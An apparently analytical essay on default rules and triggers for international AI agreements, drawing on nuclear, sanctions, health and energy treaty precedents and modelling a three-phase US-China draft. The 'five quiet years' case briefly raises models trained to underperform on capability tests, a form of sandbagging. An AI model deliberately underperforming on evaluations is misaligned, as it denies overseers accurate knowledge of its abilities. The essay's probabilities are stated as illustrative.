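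Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on its own judgement of whether benefits exceed risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee defending the change, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. One critic wrote in the post's comments that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was.

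Anthropic's last reason is strong if a pause by one company would only let less careful ones take the lead. But Anthropic made the pledge for situations in which safeguards weren't ready, so the difficulty of getting them ready is a weak reason to drop it. The ambiguity of the tests is a better reason to improve them or pause earlier than to drop the pledge.

A treaty would address the problem of acting alone, but the tests would be just as ambiguous. The United States and China could also agree to weaken a trigger shortly before it fired, if both wanted to go on developing AI. To make this harder, the treaty could require a year's delay before any weakening took effect, but a badly chosen threshold would then also stay in force for that year.

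### Five defaults

| If the trigger doesn't fire | Who gains from delay | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The present phase continues | Whoever prefers the present rules | AI outgrows the rules |
| The agreement lapses | Whoever wants no rules | A sudden race |
| Limits tighten automatically | Whoever wants stricter limits | Parties leave instead of complying |
| Leaders decide | Whoever prefers the rules that apply while they talk | The leaders disagree too |
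| Some states act without the others | Whoever stays out | Wasted restraint, or a conflict |

A default matters even if the parties eventually make a deal, because it affects what each can demand. Suppose a cap on training would benefit State A by 10 units and harm State B by 4. If there is no cap until both agree, B can demand at least 4 units of concessions from A. If the cap starts automatically, B would have to give A at least 10 units of concessions to call it off, but would offer no more than 4. The cap begins in both cases, but A makes concessions only in the first. If the two states aren't talking, the default also determines whether there is a cap.

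Referring the matter to presidents makes sense when officials lack the authority to settle it. But presidents can disagree or ignore it, so the agreement also needs a rule for what happens then. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, gave foreign ministers 15 days to resolve a dispute, after which a government could eventually take it to the UN Security Council.

International law has default rules for ending or leaving a treaty. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty can end at any time if all its members consent. If the text has no rules on ending or leaving the treaty, a member generally can't withdraw alone unless the members intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it.

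A narrow exception covers a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A drafter shouldn't rely on this exception, since members could argue that everyone had foreseen such a country.

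### What the roadmaps would leave in place

Finke states a default more clearly than most. Under his rule, members who cannot agree on conditions after five years may extend the agreement by two years or end it. He doesn't specify what happens if they also disagree about the extension, but the agreement would presumably lapse. If the limits instead continued for two years unless every member voted to end them, a government that wanted to be free of them would have to persuade all the others.

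Scher and colleagues choose the opposite default. Their agreement has unlimited duration, and the halt continues until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Countries can still leave a treaty of unlimited duration, as the United States did in 2019 when it withdrew from the intermediate-range missile treaty it had signed with the Soviet Union in 1987. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day compare the risk of a rival's secret superintelligence project with the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

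The draft therefore combines the halt with another default, action against countries that leave. A departing state would be subject to the draft's rule on attacking suspected superintelligence projects even after giving up its large chip clusters. This would discourage withdrawal but might also discourage governments from joining.

The six stages before and after this treaty have no default for a trigger that never fires. If the verification tests in Stage Three never succeeded, the two governments would presumably keep exchanging information and announcing large training runs, while the runs remained legal and chips continued to spread.

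In Plan A, the ceiling on AI capability would presumably stay at the level of the most brilliant humans for as long as people were unsure how to align anything stronger. The AI Futures Project also worries that an international agreement could collapse after countries had kept building data centres they couldn't use to improve AI. If their computing power doubled every year, they would have 32 times as much after five years, and could switch all of it to making AI more capable. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal failed.

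The AI Futures Project's domestic plan covers the case where China refuses to take part. The United States would still slow down for a while, partly because the experience would help if talks became possible later. The team estimates the American lead at four to eight months. If Chinese dominance became imminent, American companies could speed up again.

The same team offers a partial solution for cases where AI reaches a milestone but nobody acknowledges it. Its members disagree about whether strict pacing should begin today, but they all support starting a moderate trial immediately. Officials could start the trial without proving that AI had reached any particular level, and they would gain experience enforcing limits before needing stricter ones.

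Belfield makes refusal the default in individual decisions, so a company or country that failed to qualify could not proceed. A country would need a certificate to import advanced chips, and regulators would not allow a training run unless they were assured it was safe enough.

If governments won't engage with the risk of losing control of AI, the Center for American Progress advises other countries, technology companies and civil society to "keep dialogue alive" until negotiations become more promising. It also advises them to learn from scientists and climate campaigners who have done the same.

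A private project to monitor nuclear testing is a good precedent for unofficial talks on AI. In 1986, two years before the governments' own Joint Verification Experiment, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The project showed that Soviet officials would accept American monitoring, but it could not stop either country from testing. Unofficial talks on AI could similarly prepare ideas and relationships, but AI training would continue without limits in the meantime.

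| Roadmap | If limits never begin | If limits never loosen | Is the default stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (Scher and colleagues) | Talks and information exchange continue | The halt continues | Only for the halt |
| Finke | Not applicable, since limits begin at once | Members extend for two years or the agreement ends | Yes |
| Plan A | The AI race continues | The ceiling stays | Implied |
| Plan S | The AI race continues | Development stays stopped | Implied |
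| American pacing (AI Futures Project) | Companies continue, except for a moderate trial | Washington relaxes the limits if China gets too close | Partly |
| Belfield | Existing duties remain, and uncertified countries get no chips | Governments keep the rules until they repeal them | Implied |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training continues unless institutes find unacceptable risk | A stopped model presumably stays stopped | Implied |
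| The emergency scramble | Nothing changes | The interim deal provides about three months, and then it is unclear | No |
| The US-China dialogue | Officials go on meeting | Not applicable | No |

Most of these plans would leave AI development unrestricted if governments never agreed that it was time for limits. That default is reasonable for people who doubt the danger, but odd for MIRI, which thinks AI could cause human extinction. It also makes the trigger for the first restrictions the most important one to get right.

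### The test ban and its 44 countries

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty illustrates the risk of making a condition depend on too many governments. It takes effect only after 44 countries named in an annex ratify it. All 44 had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Britain, China and Russia wanted the list to include India, Pakistan and Israel, so that none of the three could keep testing while others were bound. India objected to a rule that put pressure on it to join and refused to sign.

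Thirty years later, nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but have not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

If each of 44 governments independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is about 10% (0.95^44), compared with about 90% for two governments. Requiring only 40 of the 44 would raise the chance to about 93% in this simple model, but in reality even that lower threshold would not have been met. Governments that expect to lose from a ban, or that see a rival stay out, are more likely to hold out together.

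The drafters planned for delay by allowing governments that had ratified the treaty to hold conferences on speeding up its entry into force if it wasn't in force after three years. Those governments have met roughly every two years since 1999, but they can only urge the others to ratify.

Even so, this default has been better than nothing. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly carried out nuclear explosions since the treaty opened for signature. The organisation preparing for the treaty has built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six North Korean tests. But it can't send inspectors to a suspected site until the treaty is in force, so it couldn't inspect any site in China when an American diplomat accused the country of testing in secret in February 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

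While waiting for the trigger, AI developers would probably show less restraint than the established nuclear powers did. Those powers had already learned a great deal from their tests, and a large explosion is hard to hide. A company that voluntarily stopped training large models would fall behind one that continued, and outsiders might not be able to tell which had stopped.

Some treaties can take effect even if their entry conditions are never fully met. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America set demanding conditions but let each country waive them for itself. It took effect for the first countries in 1969, and Cuba was the last to join, in 2002. An AI agreement could let willing countries start the same way, but a useful limit on frontier training would still require the United States and China to join.

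### New START runs out

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. As Finke notes, it had a ten-year term and could be extended by at most five years. The two governments extended it by the full five years in 2021, so it would end in 2026 unless they agreed on something new.

President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump ignored the offer and the treaty expired on 5 February. Trump called the treaty a "bad deal", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). A senior State Department official said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, because China was expanding its arsenal without limits.

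Very little has replaced the treaty. On the day it ended, the two countries agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. The Los Angeles Times also reported that both saw a need to start arms talks as soon as possible. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

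On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and did not mention an agreement to reduce weapons, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Daily Sabah that the summit could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations (*Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*).

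Each government is waiting for others to act. Trump wants China in the next treaty. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts first. Russia wants Britain and France to be covered if China is. While they wait, no limits apply by default, which suits any of them that wants to build more weapons.

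A lapse need not lead to this. START I, an earlier treaty between the same countries, expired in December 2009, when its replacement was almost ready. Both governments said they would continue in its spirit, and New START took effect fourteen months later. Inspections stopped in between, but the gap did little harm. When New START expired in 2026, by contrast, the two governments had not started negotiating a replacement.

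An AI agreement could provide a bridge that keeps limits and inspections in force for a year after expiry while members negotiate a successor. This would help governments that wanted to continue but had run out of time, though it would do less to hold a government that wanted to leave. New START let either country withdraw at three months' notice, so a one-year bridge in that treaty would have guaranteed only three months.

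Verification under New START also broke down long before the treaty's limits ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending required data, though both governments said they still observed the limits. An AI agreement should specify what happens if inspections stop for, say, 60 days. Otherwise, members might spend years under a limit without any confidence that others are complying.

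### Snapback: making the other side find the votes

An unusual default called *snapback* allowed UN sanctions on Iran to return in September 2025 even though two permanent members of the Security Council opposed them.

The UN Security Council needs nine votes out of 15 to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. After the 2015 nuclear deal, it lifted its existing sanctions on Iran under a resolution that allowed them to return without a vote to reimpose them. If a country in the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Iran's supporters would therefore need nine votes and no veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

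Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A proposal by Russia and China to allow another six months failed by the same margin a week later. Sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time. If the same nine countries had needed to pass new sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed them.

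Snapback still depended on who had the right to start it. In August 2020 the United States tried to use it, although Trump had taken the country out of the deal two years earlier. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the American claim, and the sanctions stayed off. Iran was by then well over the deal's limits, but the dispute was mainly about whether the United States could still invoke snapback. An AI agreement should settle whether a country that has left, or has itself stopped complying, can still declare that a trigger has fired.

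The right was also due to expire on 18 October 2025. The deadline probably pushed the Europeans to act when they did, because afterward they would have needed Russian and Chinese consent to new sanctions. They had offered to delay for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not meet those terms.

Snapback changed the legal rules by restoring sanctions on Iran, but it did not get the main parties to cooperate. Before Israeli and American attacks in June 2025, inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, fairly close to weapons grade. After sanctions returned, Iran still did not give inspectors full access to verify what had become of it. Russia and China called the return of sanctions invalid and refused to treat them as binding, which weakened their effect.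 By November 2026, Daily Sabah was reporting on a war in Iran that Trump had discussed with Xi and Putin.

The United States and China could use a snapback to make it safer to relax a limit. If they raised a training cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, either government could later present evidence of danger. The old cap would then return after 30 days unless both voted to keep the new one. A government that was behind in AI might abuse this, but the lower cap would apply to its own companies too.

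Restoring the old cap would not undo what developers had done under the new one, just as restored sanctions did not remove Iran's uranium. The agreement would need separate rules for any models trained in the meantime, such as keeping their weights under joint guard. Snapback also needs an earlier limit to return to. The United States and China have never had one for AI, so snapback could protect a limit only after they had accepted a first one.

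## Combining triggers in one agreement: a worked example

Any single trigger may fail to start an agreement's first limit. Drafters can combine several triggers so that one works when another fails, but the result depends heavily on how they combine them.

### How treaties have joined conditions

The strictest way to combine triggers is to require all of them. The Hong Kong Convention, which covers the scrapping of old ships, had three conditions for taking effect, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force*. At least 15 states had to join, with at least 40% of the world's merchant tonnage and enough yards to recycle a set share of their own fleets. Requiring all three made sense because rules that the main shipowners or shipbreakers had not accepted would have achieved little. But the process took 16 years, which would be far too slow for AI. Governments adopted the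 convention in May 2009 and met the conditions only in 2023. After a built-in wait of 24 months, it took effect in June 2025, as IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* records.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America eased the same problem with a waiver. Countries could use it "wholly or in part", according to the text held by the NUS Centre for International Law. By January 1989 the treaty was in force for 23 countries, according to Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*, although some eligible countries had not ratified it.

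The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used different rules for different steps. *Annex V*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets them out in order. The first sanctions relief required inspectors to confirm a long list of Iranian measures while the EU, the United States and the UN all took measures of their own. The next step, Transition Day, required only one of two conditions. It would come after eight years or once inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever was earlier. The eight-year date was a *backstop*, a date on which the step happens even if the other condition is never met. The last step would come after ten years, provided that the UN had not restored its old sanctions.

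When the backstop date arrived in October 2023, the United States had long since left the deal and Iran was openly breaching it. Some UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme expired on schedule, as USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* explains. The EU was also supposed to lift sanctions that day but kept them because of Iran's non-compliance, according to the Council of the EU's *Iran's nuclear agreement*. A date with no conditions attached can therefore reward a party that is breaking the rules, or the other parties may ignore it. The last step was better drafted because it included a proviso. When sanctions returned in September 2025, the proviso prevented the ten-year date from ending them a few weeks later, at least in the view of governments that accepted the snapback.

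A rule can also require some of the conditions, rather than all of them or any one. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify WHO of an outbreak that meets at least two of four conditions: it is serious, it is unusual, it may spread abroad, or it may lead to travel or trade restrictions. *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* notes that four diseases, including smallpox, are always notifiable.

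*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the two-of-four rule on 175 past disease events. One investigator applied the rule using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged in hindsight which events had been of international concern. The rule flagged 44 of the 46 events the experts judged to be of concern, but also 80 of the other 129. Edelstein and colleagues thought this a good trade, since a missed epidemic does far more harm than an unnecessary report. That reasoning would not hold for a rule that halted AI training, because a false alarm would stop training rather than just produce a report.

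Their results also suggest choosing conditions that assessors are likely to agree on. The investigator and the experts agreed on travel and trade restrictions in 96% of cases and on international spread in 81%, but on seriousness in only 50%.

### Preparing before the limits bind

An agreement can also have one trigger for preparing and a later one for imposing limits. The best model is the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (published on Likumi.lv), the treaty that created the International Energy Agency after the 1973 oil crisis. Members must always hold emergency oil reserves and have a plan ready for cutting consumption. Each member must cut consumption by 7% if the group loses 7% of its supply, and by 10% if the group loses 12%.

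The agency's staff declare that a shortage has reached one of these levels. Two committees of governments then review the finding, which stands unless a special majority votes against it within about eight days. Members then have 15 more days to act. If the staff make no finding, any member can demand one and, after 72 hours, take the matter to the governments. The figures for calculating each member's share stay fixed throughout the emergency, so no member can improve its position by changing its consumption. However, members released oil in 1991, 2005, 2011 and 2022 by separate agreement, so this well-drafted procedure has had little testing.

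Some AI proposals also separate the two steps. Scher and colleagues start verification research in Stage One, well before any limit. AI Futures Project wants strict pacing at the Automated Coder milestone but preparation now. It suggests vetting auditors and, as a trial, making companies devote 5 to 20% of their computing power to published safety research. Without preparation, it says, two countries that suddenly needed a pause might each have to shut down most of their AI chips, because neither could check what the other's chips were running. If equipment were already in place to show that chips were only running finished models, most could stay on.

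### What the rules do to the odds

These probabilities are invented for illustration. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of a crisis that both governments recognise, a 40% chance that AI crosses an agreed capability threshold, and a 25% chance that verification becomes ready. If these are independent, the chance of each happening within three years is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, 1 − 0.6³ = 78% and 1 − 0.75³ = 58%.

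The chance that all three conditions are met within three years is 0.49 × 0.78 × 0.58, or 22%, and the chance that at least one is met is 95%. Limits would therefore be unlikely if the agreement required all three conditions and almost certain if it required any one of them. The 22% figure applies only if a condition still counts after the year in which it was met. If all three had to be met in the same year, the chance would be about 6%, so the agreement should specify how long a crisis or a test result counts.

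A more sensible rule might require both ready verification and a *danger signal*, meaning either a crisis or a crossed threshold. There is a 51% chance that both conditions are met within three years. In another 38% of cases, the danger signal comes but verification isn't ready, and the agreement most needs a rule for these cases.

Treating the triggers as independent is unrealistic, so the table adds three other assumptions. In the first, a crisis frightens governments, and the yearly chance that verification becomes ready doubles to 50% from the next year on. In the second, the crisis turns governments against each other, and that chance falls to 5%. In the third, AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the yearly chance is 35% for a crisis and 70% for crossing the threshold. If it is slow, those chances are 5% and 10%.

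| Rule | Independent | Crisis speeds up verification | Crisis ends cooperation | Fast or slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22% | 28% | 17% | 22% |
| Danger signal and verification | 51% | 58% | 45% | 40% |
| Any two of the three | 68% | 69% | 66% | 55% |
| At least one | 95% | 95% | 95% | 87% |

The first two assumptions matter most for rules that require verification. The third weakens even the "at least one" rule, because a crisis and a crossed threshold are both less likely when AI progress is slow. This is partly reassuring, since slow progress leaves more time.

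An "any of these" rule increases the chance of moving to the next phase by mistake, which the table does not show. If three triggers each have a 5% chance a year of firing by mistake, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 14%.

### A draft in three phases

This draft is an example for testing, not a recommendation. Suppose the United States and China sign it on 1 July 2027. It uses the four severity levels of the draft incident trigger but leaves out that trigger's 90-day halt, so the phases can be tested on their own.

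| | Phase 1: notification | Phase 2: monitored training | Phase 3: verified limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Report incidents at level 2 or above, and training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Admit resident inspectors and power meters wherever such runs take place | Carry out no run above 10^26 FLOP, and use at most 5% of baseline chips for training |
| Trigger | 90 days after signing | Any of these: a level 3 incident, a model with a six-month time horizon, or 1 July 2030 | Both of these: a danger finding (a level 4 incident or the same time horizon) and ready verification |
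| Evidence | The date | Logs of the incident, or results on a jointly approved set of tasks | The same, plus a trial in which inspectors find 29 of 29 hidden runs |
| Who declares it | Nobody | Either government, with effect after 15 days | A panel of one American, one Chinese and one neutral expert, within ten days |
| Baseline date | 30 June 2026, for each country's list of chips | The same list, which shows where inspectors go | The same list, so later purchases add nothing to the 5% |
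| Default | It starts anyway | It starts on 1 July 2030 | A stopgap starts six months after a danger finding if verification is still not ready |

Under the stopgap, chips may only run existing models, and each government switches off any chips that inspectors can't check. The pause that opens Plan A would probably rely on a similar "inference-only verification", according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

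During Phase 1, each government prepares by passing a domestic reporting law, lending two data centres for hidden trials and approving a list of neutral experts. The two governments must also develop tasks to measure a six-month time horizon, or about 1,000 working hours, which is far beyond what METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

Phase 2 starts whether or not verification has passed a trial, because inspectors need only access to begin. It ends on 1 July 2033 if the panel has made no danger finding and inspectors have had full access. Phase 3 continues until both governments agree to relax it.

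### Case 1: a fast jump with verification unready

On 1 March 2028, an unreleased American model reaches the six-month threshold. Inspectors have so far found only 20 of 29 hidden runs in the trials.

If the US government declares this, the panel makes its danger finding by 11 March and inspectors move into the companies by 16 March. Phase 3 then waits for verification, and the stopgap starts in September. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in the six months before the stopgap starts, from half a year of work to about 17 months. Resident inspectors would observe this growth but could not stop it.

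Verification is also unlikely to become ready during the wait. If it has a 25% chance of becoming ready each year, the chance within six months is only 13%. If the danger finding doubled the effort and raised the yearly chance to 50%, the six-month chance would still be only 29%.

The draft may fail even earlier. China can't test an unreleased American model, so only the US government could declare Phase 2, and it could choose not to if it wants to keep the lead.

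### Case 2: a disputed incident

AI agents built on a Chinese open-weight model gain administrator control of an American hospital group's computers, and the group's hospitals turn patients away for 20 hours. The US government classifies the incident as level 3. The Chinese government replies that a criminal gang ran the agents and that the hospitals' own faulty software caused most of the disruption.

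The draft would settle most of this argument. It covers incidents caused by private groups. Administrator control is enough for level 3, so nobody has to decide whether 20 hours counts as serious disruption. The study of disease reports would suggest that an observable fact is a safer condition than a judgement of seriousness. Beijing could still say that the logs, which American investigators hold, are forged.

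Washington can still declare Phase 2 alone, and inspectors enter companies in both countries 15 days later. Phase 3 does not start, because the incident is below level 4.

This arrangement is prone to false alarms. In the earlier example of two honest governments, at least one mistook a harmless event for a serious one 19% of the time. With four harmless but suspicious incidents a year, the chance of at least one false declaration is 1 − 0.81⁴, or 57%. Phase 2 would therefore probably begin within a year or two even if nothing serious happened, and a government that objected to inspectors would see the three alternative triggers as a pretence.

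### Case 3: five quiet years

By July 2032, nobody has reported an incident above level 2 and no model has reached the threshold. Phase 2 began on its backstop date in 2030, so inspectors have spent two years watching training that appears harmless. Phase 3 has not started, which is the right result if AI really is safe.

If the probabilities are independent, the chance of five years without a danger signal is only 2.5%. If progress may be either fast or slow, the chance is 23%. A drafter who assumed independence would put little effort into planning for this case, although it could easily happen.

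The calm might also be false, because companies may have missed or hidden incidents, or trained models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably expose such underperformance by training a model further on the relevant tasks, but they would need access to the model itself. Having resident inspectors for two years would make a false calm less likely, which is the main argument for starting Phase 2 on a set date.

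Governments might not let the next phase start. After three uneventful years, companies would ask why they should admit foreign officials. The two presidents could also postpone the date, as they postponed the end of the trade truce, because nothing in the draft prevents a change that both governments want.

### Changing the clauses

| Clause | Possible change | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month wait before the stopgap | Cut it to 30 days | Time horizons grow 1.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold | The chance that verification is ready in time falls from 13% to 2% |
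| Either government can declare Phase 2 | Require a majority of the panel | The yearly chance of a false start falls from 57% to 11% | The share of serious incidents declared falls from 91% to 78% |
| Phase 2 starts by July 2030 | Remove the date | Inspectors never arrive without a reason | With no danger signal in three years, an 11% to 32% chance, nobody is watching |
| Only the home country tests unreleased models | Give joint testers access from Phase 1 | Neither government can hide a crossed threshold | Each side exposes its most valuable models before any danger signal |

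The first change appears to add little cost on these numbers, but the stopgap could be enormously costly if most chips had to be shut down, and a government might leave the agreement instead. Better preparation in Phase 1 would reduce that cost more than any change to the waiting period. The last change would do the most to fix Case 1, but the two governments would be least likely to accept it.

A clause modelled on the Latin American treaty could offer another way out of Case 1. It would let each government waive the requirement that verification be ready, and Phase 3 would begin once both had done so. Two badly frightened governments could then accept a limit while relying on resident inspectors and their own intelligence services. They would be taking a known risk of cheating, because inspectors in this case had missed nine of the 29 hidden runs.
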